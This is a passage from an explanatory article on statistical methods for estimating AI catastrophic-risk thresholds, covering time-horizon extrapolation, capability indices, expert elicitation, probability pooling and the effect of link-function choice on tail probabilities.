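The obvious remedy is to use longer tasks. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Open-ended tasks bring back the problem of scoring, because people may disagree about whether a model has passed.

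### Extrapolating to a 99% success rate

In December 2025, on the older suite of 170 tasks, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes for a 50% success rate and 27 minutes for 80%. These two points determine the curve. The log-odds of success rise from 0 at 50% to ln 4, or 1.39, at 80%, and going from 289 minutes to 27 takes log₂(289/27), or 3.42, halvings. The slope is therefore 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41 log-odds per halving of task length.

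The log-odds of a 99% chance are ln 99, or 4.60. Reaching that value takes 11.3 halvings of task length from the midpoint, which gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. The 99.9% horizon would be 0.13 seconds, which is less time than a person needs to read the task.

These numbers come from the formula rather than from observed reliability. If a model fails one trivial task in fifty for reasons unrelated to length, such as a broken tool or a misread instruction, its success rate can't exceed 98%, so it has no 99% horizon. In the formula, however, success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, so fitting it to these failures produces a shallow slope and places the 99% horizon at an implausibly short length. METR also fitted this curve before removing the mistaken penalty, which had flattened the curve further.

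The extrapolation magnifies small errors too. METR found that reasonable alternative fits can double the 80% horizon of recent models. If the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 were 54 minutes instead of 27 and the midpoint stayed the same, its 99% horizon would rise tenfold, to 67 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

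Estimates of catastrophic risk usually depend on the end of the curve where tasks are long and success is unlikely. A modeller might guess that an attack involves 500 hours of expert work and read the model's chance of completing it off the curve. The December 2025 figures give 6%, and the steeper curve with an 80% horizon of 54 minutes gives 2%. No task in either suite was close to 500 hours long, so the test results cannot show which estimate is closer, or whether both are badly wrong.

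### Epoch's single scale for models and benchmarks

METR's tasks have an external unit, human time. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such unit, which allows it to combine many unrelated benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the model behind it:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). C is an AI model's capability and D is a benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. Each benchmark has a slope α, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions has a low α, because a moderately capable model gets some of them right and a strong one gets some wrong.

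Overlapping tests put everything on one scale, so two AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each of them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They fitted all the values of C, D and α together by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values.

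The scores alone do not determine the scale, because predictions stay the same if you add a constant to every C and D, or double every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. Epoch rescales these values for its published index, so a threshold of 160 or a slope of 0.1 per point is meaningful only for a particular version of the index.

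The model fits benchmarks with plenty of data well, explaining on average 71% of the variation in scores on those with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. Its errors show a pattern, because a single number for each AI model cannot represent specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

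Ho and colleagues also tested the scale against METR's time horizons, which they had not used to fit it. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-5, their conversion formula gives about three hours, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. This agreement is between two sets of tests and may not extend to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR horizons extrapolated from index scores greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI systems can complete.

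A finer version of the approach gives every question its own curve. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) does this for 820 problems and 53 configurations, nearly all of them AI models at particular settings. Its method treats responses lost to technical faults as missing, whereas a simple average would count them as zeros. The paper also reports that changing how long a model thinks could move its ability by 0.6 to 0.9 log-odds units, on a leaderboard that spans about three. A modeller who enters a single x for "GPT-5.4" therefore leaves out thinking time, which matters about as much as the choice of model.

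All these fits are less reliable for very hard benchmarks. If every model scores close to zero, the scores show that the benchmark is too hard for them but give little information about how much too hard. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most scores on them lie on the flat bottom part of the curve.

### Why data cannot place an uncrossed threshold

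With a catastrophic threshold, the whole record may lie on that flat part. Suppose, in another invented example, that five AI systems score 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, and that each faces a separate threshold drawn from the same logistic distribution with a slope of 0.1 per point. Investigators establish that none of the five has crossed. The likelihood is the product of the five chances of not crossing:

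L(m) = Π 1 / (1 + exp(k(x − m)))

Every factor in this product increases as m increases.

| Midpoint | Probability of seeing no crossing |
|---|---|
| 60 | 16% |
| 80 | 74% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 120 | 99.4% |
| 150 | 99.97% |

Because the record contains no crossings, raising the midpoint always improves the fit. Software that maximises the likelihood will therefore either fail to converge or stop at a huge value that depends on its settings. The data do set a lower limit, because a record with no crossings would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring if the midpoint were below about 53. They set no upper limit, so the threshold could be just ahead or beyond what any AI system will ever reach.

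If all five systems instead share one threshold, the record rules out every value up to 60 but none above it, so a threshold of 61 fits as well as one of 6,000.

The slope is no easier to estimate, because for any midpoint above 60, a steeper curve lowers all five crossing probabilities and improves the fit. The record is even weaker evidence if nobody has seriously attempted to cause the harm.

### Separation and the corrections for it

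Statisticians call the general problem separation, which occurs when some value on the horizontal axis divides all the failures from all the successes. If systems scoring 50 or less always fail and systems scoring 60 or more always succeed, the best curve is a vertical step somewhere between those scores, and the estimated slope goes to infinity. A record with no successes is the extreme case, since any value above the highest score divides the two groups.

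The usual remedy comes from David Firth's *Bias reduction of maximum likelihood estimates* (1993). Firth showed how to reduce the bias of maximum-likelihood estimates in small samples, and Georg Heinze and Michael Schemper later showed that his method also deals with separation. For logistic regression, it maximises

ℓ + ½ ln |I|

where |I| is the determinant of the information matrix, a measure of how much the data reveal about the parameters at the values being tried. As fitted probabilities approach 0 or 1, the information shrinks towards zero and its logarithm falls without limit. This stops the estimates from running off to infinity.

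The result is finite, but with no crossings it is nearly uninformative. When Firth's method estimates both parameters from the five systems above, it gives a slope of zero and a crossing probability of one in seven at every score. A system scoring 600 would get the same 14% as a system scoring 40. The scores are evenly spaced and no system crossed, so the correction does not tilt the curve either way.

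Without a capability measure, the method estimates the probability of an event after n trials with no events as ½/(n + 1). That is 4.5% after 10 trials, 0.5% after 100 and 0.05% after 1,000. A modeller could count the same history as ten AI models, a hundred evaluations or a thousand attempts by users, so the choice of what to count could lower the estimate from 4.5% to 0.05% with no new evidence about danger.

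Firth's correction is equivalent to using the Jeffreys prior, a standard prior that statisticians designed not to depend on how the parameters are written. It includes no information about virology or computer security. The prior hardly matters when data are plentiful, but here it almost entirely determines the estimate.

Gary King and Langche Zeng addressed a related problem in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001). They studied events such as wars, for which a data set may contain thousands of times more non-events than events. Ordinary logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of such events in finite samples, and King and Zeng derived a correction. They also showed that researchers can save effort by collecting all the events and only a sample of the non-events, provided that they adjust the intercept afterwards. The adjustment subtracts

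ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (s/(1 − s))]

from the estimated intercept, where τ is the share of events in the population and s is their share in the sample. If one case in a thousand is an event and the researchers collect equal numbers of both kinds, they subtract ln 999, or 6.9.

Both parts of this work require some events. If there are no known crossings, a researcher has nothing to compare with the non-events, and τ is the quantity a threshold modeller wants to know. Rare-event corrections can improve an estimate based on twenty wars, and perhaps one based on five. With no crossings, a finite midpoint has to come from information outside the record, usually a prior from experts.

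Near misses and lesser harms can add some of that information. A modeller could fit a curve to smaller incidents, or to intermediate steps of an attack that systems do complete, and then assume how much more capability the full catastrophe requires. Fitting the curve is ordinary logistic regression. The assumed extra capability then determines the midpoint for the catastrophe, and the modeller cannot check that assumption with data on the lesser harm, however much there is.

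## Setting the parameters by expert judgement

When no AI system has crossed the threshold, the midpoint and slope have to come from experts. Hardly anyone has an opinion about log-odds per index point, so instead of asking for a slope directly, statisticians ask for quantiles, which are levels that the unknown quantity has a stated chance of falling below. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of clinical trials, notes that quantiles have clear operational definitions, so a facilitator can check that experts understand what they are estimating.

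### From two answers to a curve

In an invented example, an expert thinks that the threshold for some biological harm is 10% likely to lie below 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and 90% likely to lie below 180. Two answers are enough to fix a logistic curve. Call the scores t₁ and t₂, and convert the two probabilities to log-odds L₁ and L₂. Then

k = (L₂ − L₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

m = t₁ − L₁/k

The log-odds of 10% and 90% are −2.20 and 2.20, so k = 4.39/20, or about 0.22 per point, and m = 170. With this slope, each five-point increase in capability triples the odds.

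The expert's answers determine a probability at every score, including scores the expert wasn't asked about. The second column of the table shows some of these probabilities, and the third shows them if the same invented expert puts 5% instead of 10% on the threshold being below 160.

| Score | Crossing probability, 10% at 160 | Crossing probability, 5% at 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
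| 150 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 160 | 10% | 5% |
| 170 | 50% | 41% |
| 180 | 90% | 90% |

Halving one answer cuts the probability at 150 to a third and the probability at 140 to less than a quarter. Few people can say with confidence whether they feel 5% or 10% sure of something, so the modeller should show the expert the implied curve before using it. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) gives an example in which software fits a distribution to the expert's answers and then displays its 1st and 99th percentiles. For the original answers in our example, before one is halved, those percentiles are 149 and 191.

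Suppose the expert looks at the curve and says that the probability at 150 should be 3% rather than 1.2%. No logistic curve passes through 3% at 150, 10% at 160 and 90% at 180. A curve through the first two points would give only 59% at 180. The expert can revise one of the answers, or the modeller can try a different shape of curve. With only two answers and no feedback, they would not have discovered the conflict.

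The choice of quantiles also affects the estimate. In the invented example, an expert who gave quartiles of 165 and 175 would produce the same curve. Quartiles may be easier to judge because they are closer to even odds, but they are further from the tail. Moving the lower quartile down one point, to 164, raises the probability at 150 from 1.2% to 2.0%, while moving the 10% level down one point, to 159, raises it only to 1.7%.

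The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) builds this cycle of fitting and revising into a group meeting. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), the organisers first train the experts in probability, then collect individual judgements and fit a distribution to each. The group then agrees on one distribution, which the facilitator feeds back for a last revision. Because experts rarely reach the same beliefs, SHELF asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) reports that two facilitators usually share the work at the drug company GSK, with one leading the session and the other keeping the record and running the software.

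### The IDEA protocol

A cheaper procedure can be run by email and does not require the experts to reach a consensus. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes its four stages: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first study the question and privately give a best guess with lower and upper bounds. They then see everyone's answers under codenames and discuss the differences with a facilitator. Finally, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these mathematically.

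Experts discuss their estimates to expose misreadings and share evidence. In the guide's example, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on an Australian reef. All but one of the experts gave 0.5 or less, but the outlier raised the group's average to 10.16. After discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

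A capability threshold is a quantity, for which the protocol has a four-step question: the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best guess, and how sure the expert is that the truth lies between the bounds. The analyst then stretches or shrinks everyone's interval to the same level of confidence. With B as the best guess, L as the lowest value, C as the expert's stated confidence and S as the standard level, the new lower bound is

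B − (B − L) × S/C

and the upper bound follows in the same way. An invented expert who gives 164, 176 and 170, and is 60% sure, gets a standard 80% interval of 162 to 178.

Hemming and colleagues use this rule because it is easy to explain, but they warn that the basic protocol was not designed to produce a probability distribution. If the invented expert's belief is logistic, the rule makes the tail probability too low. The expert's 60% interval of 164 to 176 then corresponds to an 80% interval of 160.5 to 179.5, and the crossing probability at 150 is 1.0%. A curve fitted to the stretched 80% interval of 162 to 178 gives 0.4%. A modeller who wants a logistic curve should therefore fit it to the expert's original answers.

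### Murray and colleagues' cyberattack workshop

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025) is the nearest thing to a worked application in AI. This pilot study tested whether experts could turn scores on a cybersecurity benchmark into the probability of a real attack. In the scenario, a cybercrime group uses targeted phishing emails to get into the systems of an S&P 500 company, installs malware, and steals money or data or demands a ransom. The researchers divided the attack into six steps and asked experts about one, developing and deploying the malware. They left the other steps to more complete cyber risk models.

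The benchmark, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking exercises. It records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, which gives a scale of difficulty. The researchers chose five exercises relevant to malware, with solving times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and showed them to the experts from easiest to hardest. For each exercise, they asked how likely the criminals would be to create malware with an AI model if that exercise was the hardest the model could solve. The experts were to assume that the criminals had completed the earlier steps and could use the model's full capabilities. As a baseline, the researchers told them that professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without a model at 25%.

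The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, compressed into two hours online. For each exercise, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the description and enter an estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise. Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted, but two of those could not attend and two left halfway. The researchers excluded two of the remaining seven for misreading the question. The table shows the final estimates of the five people who appear in the appendix for every exercise, along with the simple means of those estimates.

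| Hardest exercise the model solves | Fastest human time | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 min | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% | 58% |

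Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time, which included OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 40–65% with a model that had mastered the benchmark. They drew a line through the answers by Bayesian interpolation, using Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, rather than fitting a logistic curve, and present the line as an illustration of the trend.

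No expert's answer was close to the 58% average for the hardest exercise. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve such problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that the exercises were isolated puzzles, whereas real malware has to work amid many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. More testing on similar exercises would not settle this disagreement, since both groups saw the same scores. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists validated mappings from laboratory evaluations to real-world risk among the field's priorities.

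The study also reversed the quantile method by fixing the capability level and asking for a probability. This was the probability that an attack step would succeed, not the probability that a threshold had been crossed. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of biological risk similarly asked for the probability of harm given a capability. To convert such answers into the probability that a threshold has been crossed, someone has to decide what success rate counts as crossing it.

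Suppose, for illustration, that the critical threshold is the level at which the model doubles the criminals' chance of success, from 25% to 50%. All three experts in group A then place the threshold between the 123-minute and the 244-minute exercise. Both experts in group B place it beyond the 330-minute exercise, but their answers don't show how far beyond.

### Pooling two probabilities

If one expert gives a crossing probability of 1% and another gives 20%, the average is 10.5%. The usual alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 4, and the square root of their product is about 0.050, which converts to a probability of 4.8%. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out, this method is the same as averaging the log-odds.

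*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the conditions under which each rule gives the correct answer. The rules give the following results for these two experts.

| Rule | Result | When it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 10.5% | One of two alternative accounts applies, with equal chances |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 4.8% | Both experts are reporting the same evidence |
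| Multiply the odds, starting from 50% | 0.25% | Independent evidence, and both would have said 50% without it |
| Multiply the odds, starting from 5% | 4.6% | Independent evidence, and both would have said 5% without it |

The last two rows use the same rule with different priors, where the prior is the probability both experts would have given before seeing their own evidence. If the prior is 50%, both experts found reassuring evidence, and their findings reinforce each other. If it is 5%, one expert found reassuring evidence and the other found alarming evidence, and the two nearly cancel out.

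People who disagree about which rule to use for rare risks mostly disagree about why the experts' estimates differ. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a case where one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the listener has no idea which to trust. It rejects the geometric mean (3.2%) in favour of the plain average (5.5%). The plain average is the right choice if only one of the experts understands the problem. It also fits the cyberattack workshop reasonably well, since the two groups held different theories of how criminals use models and could hardly both be right.

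Each rule is sensitive to a different kind of extreme answer. If the lower of the two experts says 0.001% instead of 1%, the average falls only from 10.5% to 10%, but the geometric mean falls from 4.8% to 0.16%. A single very confident optimist can therefore bring the geometric mean close to zero, while the highest answers largely determine the plain average.

Forecasters often then push the pooled probability away from 50%, which they call extremizing. They reason that each forecaster has only part of the available information and so stays too close to 50%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, within its model, that when forecasters have different amounts of information, a small push is more likely to improve a pooled forecast than to worsen it. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which extremizing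 improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

This evidence is thin for a catastrophic threshold. Tournament questions have known answers within months or years, and 50% is not an obvious neutral point for a rare event. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 would lower the two experts' 4.8% to 1.1%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) builds the prior into the pooled forecast and separates private information from what all the experts know, so it can move the forecast towards the middle when that is the right correction.

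### Averaging curves and averaging parameters

Pooling whole curves raises the same question. Suppose two hypothetical experts both use the running example's slope of 0.22 but choose midpoints of 160 and 180. The modeller can average the two probabilities at each score, or average the midpoints and draw one curve with a midpoint of 170.

| Score | First expert | Second expert | Average of the curves | Curve with averaged midpoint |
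|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10% | 0.14% | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| 160 | 50% | 1.2% | 26% | 10% |
| 170 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 180 | 98.8% | 50% | 74% | 90% |

The averaged curve is flatter because the two experts' curves rise most steeply at different scores. At a score of 170, the first curve is already levelling off and the second has only begun to climb, so their average rises by about 2 percentage points per point of capability. The curve with the averaged midpoint is steepest there and rises by 5.5 percentage points per point.

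Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, give the general formula for averaging probabilities. The variance of the result is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. In the invented example, each expert's belief about the threshold has a standard deviation of 8.3 points, and the disagreement between experts raises the pooled standard deviation to 13. Averaging the parameters instead leaves out this disagreement, so the standard deviation stays at 8.3.

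When each expert's beliefs follow a logistic curve, averaging the midpoints and the scales gives the same curve as averaging the experts' quantiles. The scale is 1/k, so averaging the slopes k instead gives a slightly different curve if the slopes differ. When the slopes are equal, as here, taking the geometric mean of the odds at every score also gives the same curve.

Howerton and colleagues recommend choosing between averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities according to what the experts' disagreement means. Averaging quantiles treats their judgements as noisy estimates of a single underlying belief, so their errors should cancel. Averaging probabilities treats each judgement as one that may be true, and keeps the spread between them. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* argues for averaging quantiles, which always gives a sharper forecast than averaging probabilities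 and can give a better one. The standard IDEA protocol also averages quantiles, mainly for simplicity.

The larger body of evidence favours keeping the spread of the experts' estimates. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, re-examined 49 expert studies in which the true values were known. In 28 of them, the averaged quantiles failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level. Averaging the probabilities is the safer default for a threshold where the low tail determines the risk and experts differ because they have different theories.

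### Anchoring

People who have just seen a number tend to give answers close to it. To counter this, experts following the IDEA protocol give their lowest and highest values before their best guess, so that the bounds are not simply a margin around it, and they see background data only after the first round. In the running example, experts would give the 10% and 90% levels before the median, and would not see the latest model's index score until the first round was over.

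The cyberattack workshop gave its experts a 25% baseline at the start, and their final estimates for the easiest exercise all fell between 25.5% and 30%. The experts may have anchored on the baseline, or an easy exercise may have warranted only a small increase. Some participants also reported feeling pulled to raise their estimate with each new exercise because they knew the difficulty was increasing. Everyone saw the exercises in the same order, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise from 27% to 58% came from this effect. Giving different experts the exercises in different orders would make it measurable.

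### Intervals that are too narrow

Experts' intervals usually contain the truth less often than their stated confidence implies, which makes the fitted slope too steep and the tail too thin. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the IDEA protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They asked 76 participants in eight groups about future events on the Great Barrier Reef and later checked the answers against what happened. The groups' 80% intervals contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% after discussion.

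The improvement was about one more correct answer per group, and the study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without discussion. Even so, the first-round shortfall is large enough to affect the model's estimates. If the running example's invented range of 160 to 180 warranted 69% confidence instead of 80%, the slope would fall from 0.22 to 0.17 and the crossing probability at 150 would rise from 1.2% to 3.3%.

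The four-step question itself partly remedies overconfidence. Hemming and colleagues' guide cites work by Speirs-Bridge and others, who found that experts were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level and the analyst standardised the interval afterwards. The workshop's published table has only one estimate per expert in each round, with no bounds, so readers cannot use it to check for overconfidence.

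A stronger remedy is to test the experts. In Cooke's method (the classical model), experts also answer questions from their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon know, and those who do well get more weight. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that the medians of performance-weighted combinations improved predictions by 58% over a simple combination of the experts' medians, compared with 29% for equally weighted distributions. The performance-weighted combination was rejected at the 5% level in only three of Cooke's 49 studies.

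Credentials are a poor substitute for such tests. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. For AI thresholds, the test questions could be about the results of uplift trials still under way. This would assume that someone who predicts those results well also knows where an uncrossed threshold lies, which nobody can yet check.

### Experts who share their sources

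The opinions of ten experts who have all read the same uplift trial are not independent. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, the average of all ten opinions is about as precise as the average of 1.8 independent ones, and adding more experts cannot raise that equivalent number above two. Agreement among the experts can come mostly from the trial they have all read, which makes it weaker evidence than it appears.

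Hemming and colleagues advise recruiting 10 to 20 people who differ in specialism, background and experience, and collecting their first estimates before they talk to one another. Adding people beyond 6 to 12 improves accuracy only slightly, so variety matters more than group size. In the reef study, most groups were at least as accurate as the median individual in the first round, which supports using groups. However, the study assigned people to groups at random, so it did not test whether deliberate variety helps.

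Discussion can itself give experts' estimates a shared source. The workshop's organisers put colleagues into different groups, but each group still settled on its own line of argument, so the result was closer to two opinions than five. One expert in group B, explaining an estimate for the hardest exercise, wrote that the discussion had shifted the question from how hard the exercise was to how closely it resembled a real network. Both members of that group ended on 38%.

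Tammet and colleagues show how to count an uncertain premise once, instead of once per chain, when several chains of reasoning depend on it. A modeller can do something similar with experts by asking each for the main evidence behind their answer, and then what they would answer without it. If every expert's midpoint moves by ten points when they set aside the same trial, the uncertainty about that trial belongs in the pooled curve as one shared source of error, which adding more experts will not average away.

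## How the choice of curve changes small probabilities

The modeller must choose a family of curves before an expert's two quantiles can determine a specific curve. The logistic is the usual choice, but other S-shaped curves pass through the same two points and give very different probabilities at scores well below both. If today's systems are still some way below the threshold, their scores fall in that lower range.

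### Three link functions and the processes behind them

A link function turns a straight line into a probability. Writing the line as η = a + bx, the three common links are

logit: P = 1 / (1 + exp(−η))

probit: P = Φ(η)

complementary log-log: P = 1 − exp(−exp(η))

Here Φ(η) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of η. The logit and probit curves are symmetric about their midpoints. The complementary log-log curve rises slowly from 0 and approaches 1 quickly.

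The probit would be right if the threshold were the sum of many small, independent contributions, because the central limit theorem makes such a sum approximately normal. Toxicologists have used a version of this argument for individual tolerances, with factors that multiply instead of adding. However, the approximation improves most slowly in the tails as the number of factors grows. *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk* (Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam, 2009) tested the approximation there. With ten factors of one plausible kind, it was close for probabilities between 10% and 90%, but where the true risk was 1 in 100,000 it gave 1 in 100 million.

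The complementary log-log link describes harms that need only one success among many chances. *Modeling Risks with Masked Causes and Variable Exposure* (Meng, Max and Vaida, 2026) derives it for a study of brain injuries in children, where the records show whether a child was ever injured but not whether it happened during sport. If injuries are independent and their expected number is μ, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−μ). Making ln μ a linear function of the predictors gives the link. For a capability threshold, μ could be the expected number of workable routes to the harm, growing by a constant factor with each point of capability. The formula no longer holds if the routes are not independent, for example if they all depend on the same scarce ingredient and so tend to fail together.

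A contest between attackers and defenders could produce the logit, though few people who use it have such a contest in mind. Suppose attackers use the best of many plans and defenders use the best of many defences. The largest of many values often follows a Gumbel distribution, and the difference between two independent Gumbel variables with the same spread follows a logistic distribution.

### The same two quantiles, four different tails

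In the invented running example, the threshold has a 10% chance of lying below 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a 90% chance of lying below 180. Every link in the table passes through those two points. The table also includes the cauchit, P = ½ + arctan(η)/π, which has extremely heavy tails.

| Score | Probit | Logit | Complementary log-log | Cauchit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.000015% | 0.015% | 0.10% | 2.6% |
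| 140 | 0.006% | 0.14% | 0.48% | 3.4% |
| 150 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 160 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 170 | 50% | 50% | 39% | 50% |
| 180 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

At 150, the complementary log-log probability is about four times the probit probability. At 140 it is 80 times as large, and at 130 about 7,000 times. Far below the midpoint, each ten-point drop divides the logit probability by nine and the complementary log-log probability by 4.7. The probit probability shrinks by a larger factor with each further ten-point drop, because the exponent in the normal density contains the square of the distance from the midpoint.

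The mirror image of the complementary log-log, P = exp(−exp(−η)), applies when harm is feasible only after every one of many obstacles has been overcome. This curve gives a probability of 0.002% at 150 when drawn through the same invented quantiles. Whether an attacker needs just one of many routes or must overcome all of many obstacles therefore changes the probability about a thousandfold, even though the expert's quantiles are the same.

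Part of the disagreement between the curves comes from which probability levels the expert gives. Meng and colleagues note that the logit approximates the complementary log-log when probabilities are small, since both are then close to exp(η). That holds only if the two curves have the same intercept and slope. Here the slopes differ, because going from 10% to 90% in 20 points requires a slope of 0.22 for the logit and 0.15 for the complementary log-log. If the expert had given the 1% and 10% levels instead, the two slopes would be almost the same. At an equal distance below the 1% level, the logit would give 0.09%, the complementary log-log 0.10% and the probit 0.04%. A low quantile is harder for an expert to judge, but using one makes the small probabilities depend much less on the choice of link.

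A thin-tailed curve can still give cautious estimates if its slope is shallow enough. A report for the UK's Food Standards Agency describes an early proposal to calculate a "virtually safe dose" of a carcinogen, at which the response might be as low as 1 in 100 million. The proposal used a probit line, which its authors considered conservative. In the invented example, the probit has the lowest tail of the four curves in the table because the two quantiles fix its slope.

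### Why results near the midpoint cannot decide

Between scores of 160 and 180, the probit and logit never differ by much more than one percentage point. At 165, they give 26.1% and 25.0%. If the curve described a population of independent trials, an experimenter would need about 13,000 trials at that score to distinguish the two with 80% power. At 150, where they give 0.5% and 1.2%, about 1,500 trials would be enough. Nobody has such trials, and they cannot exist for a single unknown threshold.

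Gündüz and Fokoué (2015), in *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions*, prove that the logit and probit are equivalent for prediction, but their test is whether both curves put a case on the same side of 50%. That is enough to sort patients into likely and unlikely diabetics, one of their examples, but it doesn't distinguish a probability of 1% from one of 0.01%. They also quote the mathematician William Feller, who complained that the normal, the Cauchy and other distributions fitted the supposed evidence for a universal law of logistic growth just as well as the logistic did.

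Crump and colleagues show that the choice of distribution can greatly change estimates of low-dose risk. A US National Research Council committee had recommended basing these estimates on a log-normal distribution of human thresholds. At a dose where the log-normal gave a risk of 1 in 100,000, a gamma distribution that agreed fairly closely with it through most of the observable range gave 1 in 100. The log-normal fitted best in only 38 of 198 data sets on human variability, and most differences in fit were very small. Crump and colleagues also point out that a distribution can match the log-normal exactly for every risk above 1% and then drop to zero at half the dose that gives a 1% risk, so no experiment confined to risks above 1% could distinguish the two.

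AI evaluations have the same problem at the other end of the curve. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's time-horizon data with a Weibull curve, which allows the rate of failure among runs that have not yet failed to rise or fall as the task goes on. The Weibull fitted better for seven language models and the logistic for another seven. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR has 228. According to Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible process, but concedes that the data do not favour it.

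METR's March 2026 review of its own modelling, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, tried a wider set of curves, including a Cauchy curve, several smoothers and a logistic with a ceiling of 99.5%. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated 50% time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods. The Weibull curve, most of the logistic versions and one of the smoothers predicted held-out tasks about equally well.

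Even a perfectly measured curve would not show what process produced it. Hamilton's Weibull fits all had a shape parameter below 1, which Ord reads as evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the same kind of curve can arise when the hazard within every task is constant, as long as tasks differ in difficulty. The long tasks that agents complete are then mostly ones with a low hazard, so the average curve flattens. Repeated runs can help distinguish the two explanations, because two runs of one task succeed or fail together more often when difficulty varies a lot between tasks. Applying this to METR's older suite, Zhao finds evidence against a constant or falling hazard for five frontier models. In the newer suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Both results assume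 that runs are independent given the task, and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer. A modeller who chooses the complementary log-log because there are many routes to an attack therefore needs evidence about the routes, which a good fit does not provide.

### Uncertainty about the midpoint and slope

The parameters add their own uncertainty. On the logit scale, the log-odds at score x are k(x − m). If the errors in k and m are small and independent, with standard deviations σ_k and σ_m, the variance of the log-odds is roughly

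k²σ_m² + (x − m)²σ_k²

Error in the midpoint contributes the same variance at every score, while the variance from error in the slope grows with the square of the score's distance from the midpoint. In the invented example, suppose the midpoint could be off by 5 points and the slope by 0.05. The two errors then contribute about equally at a score of 150, but at 140 the slope contributes almost twice as much variance as the midpoint. The table shows the crossing probability at 150.

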